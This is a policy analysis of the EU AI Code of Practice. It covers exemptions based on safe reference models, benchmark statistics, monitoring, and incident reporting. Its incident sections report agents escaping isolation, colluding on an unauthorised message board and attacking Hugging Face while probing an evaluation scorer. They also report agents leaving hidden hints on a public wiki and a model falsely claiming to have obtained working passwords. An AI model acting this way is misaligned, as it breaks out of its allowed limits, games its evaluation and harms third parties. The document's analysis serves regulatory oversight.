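| Duty | Normally | With the claim |
|---|---|---|
| External evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | Independent evaluators test the model for each risk | Not needed for that risk |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | They get the most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards | Not needed for that risk |
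| Six-monthly updates of the Model Report (Measure 7.6) | Required for the signatory's most capable models | Not needed if the claim holds for every identified risk |
| Public summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not needed |
| Public summary of the Framework (Measure 10.2) | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not needed if all the signatory's models qualify |

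This saves the signatory less work than Campos's description suggests. The signatory must still identify the risks, run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable, send the AI Office a Model Report and report serious incidents. It can write one report for several models only if a reader couldn't understand the assessment of one without the others.

Measure 10.2 doesn't specify whether a model must qualify for every risk before its provider can skip the public summary. The claim should have to cover every identified risk. Otherwise, a company could withhold a worrying biology result because its model was weak at hacking.

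The signatory judges for itself whether its model qualifies, and must justify the claim in the Model Report. If it sends an interim report first, it can leave the justification for the full report. The model may then have been on the market for up to 15 business days before the AI Office learns why the signatory considered outside testing unnecessary.

When a developer claims that a closed model is as safe as an earlier one, outsiders lose much of the evidence that could show the claim is wrong. Outside evaluators then have no right to early access or to the version without safeguards, and the public gets no summary. Less evidence is lost if the new model is open-weight, because anyone can download and test it.

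### Which models can serve as a reference

A safe reference model must meet three conditions. The signatory must know enough about it, which is the condition most open to dispute. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The remaining condition concerns its history, and a model can meet it in either of two ways:

- it was on the market before the Code's publication;
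- it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has received its Model Report.

The cut-off date is 10 July 2025, when the Commission published the Code (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

The history condition excludes many open-weight models. If a provider hasn't signed the Code, the models it has released since July 2025 can't serve as references unless it volunteers a Model Report. This is true even if a signatory has downloaded the weights and tested the models for months.

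### How much the signatory must know about the reference

The signatory needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's relevant architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances (what the model's set-up lets it do, such as use tools) and safety mitigations. A signatory automatically meets this condition for any model it developed itself, and for any model about which it has all the information it would need for a full risk assessment, "including the model parameters".

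A signatory that can't use either of these two shortcuts may still try to prove that it knows enough. The table applies the condition to four candidates.

| Candidate | Does a shortcut apply? | What the signatory may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier model | Yes | Old records |
| A rival's closed model | No | Weights, training record, internal test results, details of the safeguards |
| A rival's open-weight model | Probably not on the strength of the weights alone | Training record, internal test results |
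| A model released with its data and code | Probably, if the release is complete | Internal test results, safeguards outside the published files |

#### Its own earlier model

The shortcut for a signatory's own models is generous, because a developer can lose knowledge of its old models as engineers leave and records disappear. The Commission accepts that providers of models from before August 2025 may be unable to retrieve some information about the training data. These are largely the same models that can serve as references without a Model Report.

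The wording covers only models "developed by" the signatory, not all models for which it is the provider. Suppose Maasveld completes its assessment of Heron, and the developer then publishes Heron 2. Maasveld is the provider of both but developed neither, so it would have to show what it knows about the first Heron before using it as a reference for the second. A company that hired a contractor to train its earlier model could have to do the same, which would be easier if its contract had secured the training record.

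#### A rival's closed model

A signatory can query a rival's closed model, measure some of its capabilities and read the rival's published reports. That would rarely give the signatory sufficient visibility, because it doesn't have the weights, can't see how the safeguards work and may not notice when the rival changes the model. The rival's Model Report would help a lot, but the rival sends it to the AI Office, not to competitors.

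Two companies could agree to share what is needed. The Code's recital on cooperation mentions sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, but giving a competitor the weights of a commercial model would go much further.

#### A rival's open-weight model

Someone could argue that open weights are enough. A competent team with the weights, like Maasveld, can do much of the full assessment without the developer, and the Code doesn't strictly require a review of the training data. Appendix 2.2 also requires a wide safety margin to allow for "a lack of information about the reference model", which would be pointless if a signatory always needed complete information.

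On the stricter reading, a signatory needs the weights and other information as well. The best evidence for this reading is the Code's glossary, which defines "including" as introducing "the minimum required" and indicating that there are further items. Under that definition, "including the model parameters" makes the weights part of the minimum, and a signatory with only the weights would not have "all information" needed for the assessment.

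The stricter reading of the shortcut is the better one. The passage about missing information still makes sense under that reading, because it can apply to a signatory that doesn't use a shortcut and instead tries to prove that its knowledge is sufficient. Such a signatory could combine the weights with its own tests and published reports, and allow a wider margin for what it doesn't know.

How much a signatory can learn from a reference model's weights should depend on the risk, since a model is a reference only "with regard to a systemic risk". For cyber offence, the signatory can measure most of what matters by running the model. For loss of control, the signatory needs to know whether the model behaves well only because it recognises tests. The signatory is unlikely to be able to determine this from the weights alone, but the training record might help.

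#### A model released with its data and code

This is the strongest outside candidate. The signatory can check the training data for dangerous material or tampering, and can see how the developer trained the model to refuse requests. It won't have the developer's unpublished test results, but it can run its own tests.

The candidate may be of little practical use, because a reference model limits how capable the new model can be and developers seldom release their most capable models this completely. It is also unclear whether a model too weak to present systemic risk can be a reference. In the Code's glossary, "model" normally means a general-purpose model with systemic risk, but the entry for "similar model" covers models with or without systemic risk and includes safe reference models.

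### Comparing the new model with the reference

Once it has a reference, the signatory must show three things about the new model under Appendix 2.2.

After identifying the ways the new model could cause harm, the signatory must not reasonably foresee any that differ materially from those for the earlier model. If the new model can operate a web browser and the earlier model could only write text, an attacker could use the new one to carry out a fraud from start to finish, so the claim may fail on this point even if both models have the same knowledge.

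The new model must score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on state-of-the-art but "light-weight" benchmarks. These benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The signatory can disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.

The signatory must not know of any difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially, and it must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased.

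A closed model is a poor reference for an open-weight one. Suppose a company protects its closed model with classifiers and account monitoring, and wants to publish the weights of a new model with identical scores. Anyone who downloads the new model can run it without these protections. The Code lists release strategy and vulnerability to the removal of safeguards among its sources of systemic risk. Using an open-weight model as the reference for a closed one is easier to defend, since the closed model keeps protections that the open-weight one has lost.

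The glossary also specifies that each comparison is between single versions of models. If a signatory shows that a version with filters matches the reference, it can't rely on that result for a version with fewer filters or more tools. It would need a separate comparison for each version it wants to exempt.

#### What 250 questions can show

Suppose a signatory tests both models on a biology benchmark with 250 questions. The reference model gets 60% right and the new model 62%. The signatory describes the scores as equal within the margin of error.

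A score based on a limited number of questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind. For a true success rate *p* and *n* questions, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance variation, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/250) ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 percentage points. The comparison involves two such scores. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

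√(0.031² + 0.031²) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the new model's lead therefore runs from about −6.5 to +10.5 points. The new model may be slightly worse than the reference, or it may be ten points better. A two-point gap proves little in either direction.

The signatory should have to show that any increase in capability is smaller than a limit it fixed in advance. It is right that the difference isn't statistically significant, but significance is the wrong standard here. A test with very few questions will almost never find a significant difference, so a company could support its claim by testing less.

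If the limit is three points and the models are equally capable, the signatory would need about 3,300 questions to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the new model is no more than three points better. If it used the 250-question test to show that the new model was no better at all, the new model would have to score about seven points lower than the earlier one, or roughly 53%.

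A better design is to give both models the same questions and compare their answers one by one. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference. If the models disagree on only 15% of the questions, the standard error of the difference falls from 4.4 points to 2.4, and the signatory would need only about 1,000 questions to rule out a three-point increase. This design requires the reference model's answer to each question. The signatory can easily get those answers for its own models and for open-weight ones, but for a rival's closed model it may have only a published total.

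The signatory should also rerun both models with the same tools, prompts and budget, because changing the prompt alone can noticeably change a score, as it did in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2. A company that plans to use a model as a reference should therefore keep the model's weights after withdrawing it from sale.

The new model's scores must all be no higher than the earlier model's, so the more benchmarks the signatory runs, the more likely an equally capable model is to fail by chance. With ten independent benchmarks, such a model has only about a 0.1% chance of scoring no higher on any of them, ignoring ties. Some allowance for error is unavoidable, but the allowed margin is "negligible" and Appendix 2.2 requires a safety margin for measurement errors, so the uncertainty should count against the claim.

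The AI Office could hold signatories to this because the benchmarks must meet the Code's general standard for evaluations. Its glossary lists large enough samples, statistical significance and statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) as ways to show that an evaluation is sound. A "light-weight" benchmark can be cheap or automatic to run, but it should still have enough questions to support the conclusion.

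#### What the benchmarks leave out

Equal scores are weak evidence that two models are equally safe if the questions are too easy. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench, so even a model much better at hacking could not score higher.

Some capabilities may have no suitable benchmark. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi et al., 2025) used a language model to sort almost 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks according to the EU's lists of capabilities and propensities. It found none that tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously, all of which are central to loss of control.

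This undermines the benchmark condition for the risk that is already the hardest to assess. If the signatory runs only the usual benchmarks, the results can't show that the new model exceeds the reference model on an ability that none of them measures. The signatory would then formally meet the condition, but its conclusion would depend on its knowing of no other reason for concern. The study looked at widely used benchmarks, so specialised tests may cover some of the missing abilities, and the language model that classified the questions will have made some mistakes. Neither limitation does much to strengthen the case of a signatory that relies on the usual benchmarks.

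The later EuroSafeAI index covers loss of control, but its safety score mainly measures how a model behaves. Appendix 2.2 calls for benchmarks of what a model can do. A model with more dangerous abilities and better refusals could score as safer than the reference model. For loss of control, a signatory should therefore support its claim with longer practical tests, and the AI Office would have good reason to reject a claim based on standard benchmarks alone.

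### How the clause developed

The European Commission published a first draft of the Code in November 2024. Its drafters described it as high-level, with only "glimpses of more concrete provisions". A second draft followed in December. By March 2025, after 690 survey responses to the two drafts, recognisable early versions of the clause had appeared.

Commitment II.4 of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required signatories to take "safe originator models" into account when analysing risks. Commitment II.11 required them to obtain independent external assessments before release unless the model could "be deemed sufficiently safe". It also provided for further external assessments after release, without repeating that exception.

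The final Code uses a single pair of definitions in Appendix 2 to determine both when a signatory can skip the external evaluation and when it can refuse free access after release. It also replaces the term "originator" with "reference". "Originator" suggests that the new model was derived from the earlier one, for example by fine-tuning or compression. The final text doesn't require this and relies instead on how much the signatory knows about the reference model.

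The drafters had said in March that they wanted to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", because companies could exploit them. Benchmark scores are a proxy for danger, and an exemption that depends on them gives companies a reason to choose tests that produce the result they want. The conditions on scenarios and known differences in Appendix 2.2 limit this, since a signatory can't qualify on scores alone.

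### Untested references and gradual increases

It seems odd that a model can count as a safe reference simply because it is old. A model released in June 2025 may never have been assessed under the Code, and its provider has until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Until then, a signatory could use that model to avoid an external evaluation of a new one.

The objection is strongest for weaknesses that nobody has looked for. The signatory must have no reasonable grounds to think that the old model's risks are unacceptable, but a lack of evidence of such risks doesn't show that the model is safe. Better tools may also have made the old model more dangerous since its release.

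The rule has limited practical effect, however, because its cut-off date doesn't move. When the chairs of the drafting groups finished the Code in July 2025, they named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. A new frontier model will be far more capable than any of these, so none of them can serve as its reference. The rule mainly helps with smaller or cheaper models at or below the mid-2025 frontier in capability. The AI Office could still reasonably ask what the signatory has learned about the old model since its release.

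Gradual increases are a more serious problem, because a signatory may disregard a minor increase in capability and the exemption doesn't cap the total over several releases. Suppose each of five successive models scores two points higher than the last on a 250-question test. No single increase would be distinguishable from chance, but the fifth model would score ten points higher than the model that outsiders originally tested. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with existing open-weight models raised the same problem.

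An important question is whether a model that qualified as similarly safe by comparison can become a reference for later models. A reference released after July 2025 must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A signatory could argue that a similarly safe model has done this, because it did everything the Code required of it. But Appendix 2.2 also refers to "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process, which implies that such a model has not completed all of it.

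The second interpretation would prevent most of the drift, because each new model would have to match the last one that went through the whole process, including the external evaluation. The AI Office could apply it easily by asking for a list of which earlier models were externally evaluated and which qualified by comparison. The Code doesn't explicitly settle which interpretation is correct, so guidance on this would be useful. It also isn't clear whether the AI Office's restriction on "marginal-risk" clauses extends to comparisons under Appendix 2.

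### When a reference loses its status

A reference model can turn out to be less safe than its provider thought. For example, a researcher might find a simple way to make it give accurate instructions for producing a toxin. If it loses its status as a reference as a result, any signatory whose model relied on it for that risk has six months either to find another suitable reference model or to meet all the duties the signatory had skipped, including the external evaluation.

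Six months is a long time for a model that may share the same flaw to stay on the market without an outside test. Some delay is reasonable, because the signatory has to find evaluators and give them time to work. The Code also doesn't specify who decides that a reference model has lost its status, and the signatory has an interest in deciding late.

Other duties can apply before the six months end. A serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" can require a signatory to update its Model Report within a reasonable time, and the glossary includes safe reference models in that term. If the update shows that the new model's risk is no longer acceptable, the signatory must act under Measure 4.2, for instance by restricting or withdrawing the model, even if it still has time left to complete the skipped work.

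This safeguard is much weaker for open-weight models, because the company can't recall downloaded copies if an external evaluation finds a problem after release. A company that plans to publish weights should be cautious about relying on a comparison with an earlier model, even where the Code would allow it.

### The exemption from security duties

Separately, Commitment 6 exempts a model from the Code's security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing such a model, because a better one is available for free.

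Unlike Appendix 2, the exemption doesn't require the signatory to show that the downloadable model is safe, know how its developer trained it or point to a Model Report. Heron would seem to count, even though its licence excludes the EU. But the exemption covers only security, so a dangerous model that is slightly weaker than a dangerous open-weight one still needs a full risk assessment, with external evaluation.

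The exemption will cover more closed models as open-weight models improve. If open-weight models trail the best closed models in other abilities by about as much as UK AISI found in hacking, a closed model could become exempt within a year of its release, while customers are still using it. The corresponding commitment in the third draft had no such exemption. It required protection at least equivalent to SL3, one of the security levels for model weights defined by RAND, an American research institute.

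The text requires the model's "capabilities" to be inferior without specifying which ones. A closed model might be worse than an open-weight model at programming and mathematics but better at biology, and someone planning a biological attack would have reason to steal it. The exemption should therefore apply only if a single open-weight model is better at every capability that matters for systemic risk. Comparing average scores, or choosing a different open-weight model for each capability, would defeat the exemption's purpose.

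The reasoning about theft also doesn't cover everything in Commitment 6, which includes protection against insiders who sabotage a model or tamper with its training data. If an employee planted a backdoor in a widely used service, it would be just as harmful even if a better model were available on the internet. Article 55 of the Act requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk and contains no comparable exemption, so a signatory that relied on the Code to drop these protections entirely could still be in breach of the Act.

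## Following a model's risk after release

Any risk assessment done before release is partly a prediction of how people will use the model. After release, the provider can compare that prediction with what happens, but only if it can see what users do.

The company that runs a closed model can keep every prompt and answer, any hidden reasoning, and details of the account behind each request, such as payment records and login times. It can connect requests that look harmless individually and close the account.

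An open-weight developer's logs cover only its own service and are a poor guide to copies run elsewhere. Someone planning a crime has good reason to avoid a service that keeps records, so a low rate of misuse among paying customers is weak evidence of a low rate among people who downloaded the weights.

Attacks are hard to find even in complete logs. Suppose one conversation in a million is part of an attack, and a classifier catches 99% of such conversations but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. For each real case, staff would have about 1,000 false alarms to check. They need other clues, such as several accounts that share a payment card.

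### The monitoring methods in Measure 3.5

Measure 3.5 of the Code, as published on the Future of Life Institute's site, requires signatories to monitor their models after release and lists 11 example methods. A signatory must take the examples into account but needn't use them all. A signatory that builds the model into its own products must monitor it there too.

| Method | Closed model | Open-weight model, for copies run elsewhere |
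|---|---|---|
| Collect feedback from users | Works | Only from users who volunteer it |
| Offer reporting channels, including anonymous ones | Works | Works if the person reporting knows which model was involved |
| Provide incident forms | Works | Same limit |
| Pay people who find flaws | Works, and the provider can fix the flaw for everyone | Finds flaws, but a fix reaches only those who download it |
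| Support community tests and leaderboards | Works through the service | Works well, because everyone can test the same files |
| Talk to people the model affects | Works | Works |
| Search code repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Works | Works, and is often the main source |
| Support scientific research | Works, but researchers need access | Works well |
| Log and analyse inputs and outputs while protecting privacy | Works | Doesn't work |
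| Collect information on breaches of the usage rules | Works through account records | Only when a breach becomes public |
| Monitor what outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning | Works | Not needed for the model itself, since the example covers models without public weights |

Most of the methods still work in some form after publication, but many depend on someone else noticing the harm and naming the model. Only logging could show how often people misuse a model, so a provider without logs has to guess at the probability of harm.

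De Gregorio reached a similar conclusion about an earlier draft of the Code. He argues that users who run a model themselves can bypass limits on the number of requests, access controls, watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output) and monitoring.

It is also unclear when monitoring of an open-weight model can stop. Under the Code's definition, post-market monitoring lasts until the model is retired from the market. A closed model's provider retires it by switching off the service. But a provider of open weights can delete the files from its own page and claim to have retired the model while other sites still offer copies and people still use them.

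### Free access for outside evaluators

Signatories must also let outsiders keep testing the model. For each systemic risk, Measure 3.5 requires them to give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market;
- that version's chain of thought, if available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, along with its chain of thought where available.

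The signatory can provide this access through an API, on its premises, on hardware that it supplies, or by publishing the weights. Publishing the weights covers the first two items because anyone who runs the model can read all of its output, though evaluators still have to pay for the computers.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't give evaluators access to the helpful-only version if the developer has kept one private. The published model has been trained to refuse some requests. An evaluator can try to undo that training, but this may leave some refusals in place or damage the model's other abilities, so a low score would be hard to interpret. The provider should therefore give evaluators the helpful-only version separately, preferably through an API, since publishing it would give everyone a model without refusals.

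Maasveld, the invented company that sells an assistant built on Heron, can't share a helpful-only version of the model because it doesn't have one. Heron's developer may have one.

The measure gives evaluators some protection. The signatory may use their results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and can't train on their test inputs or outputs without express permission. It also can't take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow certain rules. They must, for example, follow the signatory's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can delay publication by no more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. METR had less freedom when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, because OpenAI had to approve its report.

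### Reporting serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines for an initial report.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
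| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time to report starts when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement. The signatory must report without waiting for proof if it suspects that involvement is reasonably likely.

The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the signatory's response. Until the incident is resolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the harmful outputs. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission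 of wrongdoing.

#### What counts as serious

The Act's definition of a serious incident fits models badly. As quoted by DLA Piper (2025), Article 3(49) describes an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of fundamental-rights law. It refers to systems, although Article 55 deals with models. It also requires actual harm, so a cybersecurity breach that damages nothing might not qualify. The Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately, which gives signatories less room to argue that they need not report one.

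The law isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a provider has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. This uncertainty has already mattered in practice. The article reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the Hugging Face breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

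Near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, have no separate reporting deadline. A signatory has to mention them when they form a pattern connected to a serious incident.

#### Tracing harm to a modified copy

Suppose criminals download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and use it to shut down a city's water pumps. The two-day deadline applies only once the provider learns that its model was involved, and it may never learn this. Investigators would have to establish several things first:

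1. **That the attackers used AI at all.** The damaged systems may show only the commands they received, and a person could have typed the same ones.
2. **Which model they used.** If the police seize the attackers' computer, they can compare the weights on it with published ones. A hash won't match, because fine-tuning changes the file, but fine-tuned weights usually stay close enough to the original numbers for a direct comparison to work. Without the computer, investigators have only the model's outputs, which are much weaker evidence.
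3. **Whether the dangerous ability came from the original or the modification.** They would have to test both versions on the same tasks.

The original provider can help with the last two steps, but it has no record of what the attackers typed. The Code allows for this by letting signatories record what they don't yet know. A report from the provider could therefore meet every deadline and still contain little about the cause.

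Someone who modifies a model after its release may become the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. People who use a model to commit crimes are unlikely to file incident reports.

### Where the evidence came from in real incidents

#### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models for spying. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. It divided the attack into small tasks and told Claude that the work was defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

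Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service in September, spent about ten days tracing its extent, closed the accounts and warned the affected organisations. It could also see from its records that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which helps in estimating how reliable such attacks are. None of the victims could have seen that the same group was using the same model to attack the others.

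However, Anthropic didn't publish its logs, so outsiders had to take much of the account on trust.

#### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. If OpenAI first had a reasonable suspicion on 20 July, the Code's five-day limit for reporting a cybersecurity breach would have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the attack began.

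Commission officials said at the end of July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Reconstructing the attack required evidence from several sources. Hugging Face's forensic work showed what the intruders did on its systems, and OpenAI's records linked the intruders to OpenAI's agents. METR then examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

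That conclusion matters for assessing loss of control, and nobody could have reached it from the evidence on Hugging Face's servers alone. If someone had run the same agents on an open-weight model and then deleted the files, investigators might have had only the victim's evidence.

The case also shows that having logs doesn't mean anyone reads them. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the Commission has since asked providers of the most advanced models whether they run them in environments the models can't escape.

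#### Criminal chatbots

A smaller case from June 2025 allows a direct comparison between a closed and an open-weight model. The security company Cato Networks examined two criminal chatbots sold as WormGPT. One used xAI's Grok, a closed model, and the other used Mistral's open-weight Mixtral. The researchers identified the models by getting the chatbots to reveal their instructions.

xAI could look for the first seller's account in its logs and close it. If the second seller ran a private copy, Mistral had no account to close and no way to count the customers. A more careful seller would also have hidden the model's name. De Gregorio mentions another product, Xanthorox AI, which appeared on criminal forums in early 2025 and was built to run on private infrastructure.

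A regulator should be careful with counts of reported misuse. If most well-documented cases involve closed models, one reason may be that the operators of closed models have the records needed to document misuse.

### Whistleblowers, complaints and researchers

The AI Office also gets information outside the provider's official reporting, through a whistleblower tool for engineers, contractors and others with a professional connection to a provider. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that whistleblowers can write in any EU language through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions without giving their names.

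Employee reports are most useful for facts that outsiders can't discover. An employee may know that managers ignored a bad test result before publishing a model's weights, which nobody could learn from the weights. An anonymous report can be hard to verify, but the AI Office can use it to decide which documents to request. The Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

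Under Article 89(2) of the EU AI Act, companies that build AI systems on someone else's general-purpose model can complain if they suspect that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55. They must give their names, explain why they qualify to complain, and set out their reasons, with evidence where possible. If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the European Commission must hear the complainant's views before closing the proceedings.

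These companies can provide valuable evidence about open-weight models because they have usage logs that the developer lacks. A company building on a closed model may hesitate to complain about a supplier that could raise its prices or end its access. Maasveld can't use this source of information for Heron because it is the provider itself.

A victim of an attack carried out with an AI model, such as a hospital, could write to the AI Office, but neither the Office's general complaints tool nor the downstream channel would fit its complaint. The general tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, and only companies that build on the model can use the downstream channel.

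Independent researchers have no special access, but they can find what a provider has missed or not disclosed. Four cybersecurity experts studied DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers, and found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had used it between 11 May and 2 July 2026 to store results and leave hints for later agents. They counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some of the agents also tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

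The Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but wouldn't say when. The researchers could do their work only because the agents happened to leave their messages on a website that outsiders could read and to name the company they came from. Agents running on a private copy of an open-weight model might do neither.

### Stopping a service and recalling weights

When the evidence shows a serious problem, the Commission can ask a provider under Article 93 of the Act to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A provider with a systemic-risk model can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a requested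 measure.

That process may be too slow in an emergency, so Article 5(3) of the European Commission's implementing regulation allows interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. The case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest covered by the Act. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one before a full investigation.

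The text provides for these measures "before opening proceedings" but doesn't mention ordering them afterwards. A provider might also object, as it could to a demand for weights, that an implementing regulation can't enlarge the Commission's powers. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict or withdraw a model, so the regulation only makes this possible sooner. By December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had used the power.

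Edwin Weijdema of the data-protection company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance may hurt more than a fine.

An order to change or withdraw a hosted model works because the provider can switch off the service, remove a tool or add a filter for every user. If the provider has kept the weights secure, withdrawal ends nearly all use of the model.

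The provider of an open-weight model can take down its own download page, close its paid service and publish a safer version, but none of this affects copies that people already have. The Act defines recall of an AI system as getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling its use, and the provider can do none of these to a file on someone else's computer. The Commission could act against other companies that place products containing the model on the EU market, but not easily against a private user.

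#### Why more of the evidence has to come before release

A simple formula shows how much this difference can matter. Let *q* be the chance that a model has a dangerous ability that its tests missed, *h* the harm this would cause per month and *t* the number of months before the harm stops. The expected harm is

*q* × *h* × *t*.

Suppose the provider of a closed model would find and fix the problem within two months, while criminals would keep using an open-weight model for 24 months, until something better replaced it. With the same *q* and *h*, the expected harm is 12 times as high for the open-weight model. Monitoring after release can't shorten *t* by much, so the open-weight provider would need to reduce *q* to a twelfth, for example from 6% to 0.5%, to bring the expected harm down to the same level. It can do that only with better evidence before release.

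The Code sets the same reporting deadlines for closed and open-weight models, so the deadlines don't reflect this difference. An interim order against an open-weight model would be most effective just before publication, but at that point the AI Office may have only the notification and the Framework to support the order.

Providers can reduce the problem by offering the model as a service before releasing its weights. Measure 5.1 lists such a delay as an example of a safety measure. During the delay, the provider could study real use, outsiders could test the model, and the AI Office could read the report. Moonshot planned 11 days between launching Kimi K3 as a service and publishing its weights, which by the Code's standard would have been too short for most evaluations.

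#### Comparing the risk with models already available

Developers of open-weight models can object that this calculation uses the wrong *h*. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, a new one adds little harm, however long it stays in circulation. Nobody can recall the older models either, which strengthens the objection. Withholding the new model would then deprive researchers and small companies of its benefits without making anyone safer.

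This argument is good when the facts support it, and OpenAI relied partly on such a comparison when it published gpt-oss. But the provider should compare the new model with models that criminals can already use without safeguards, which rules out a well-protected closed model. The new model also has to be no better at the particular task, no cheaper to run and no easier to modify. The provider needs the same capability tests before release to establish all this, so the argument changes what it has to prove more than how much evidence it needs.

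The AI Office also restricts such "marginal-risk" arguments, and a developer can't use them anyway if its model is the most capable open-weight one. GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at hacking that CAISI had tested by September 2026, so its developer couldn't argue that an equally capable hacking model was already available to download.
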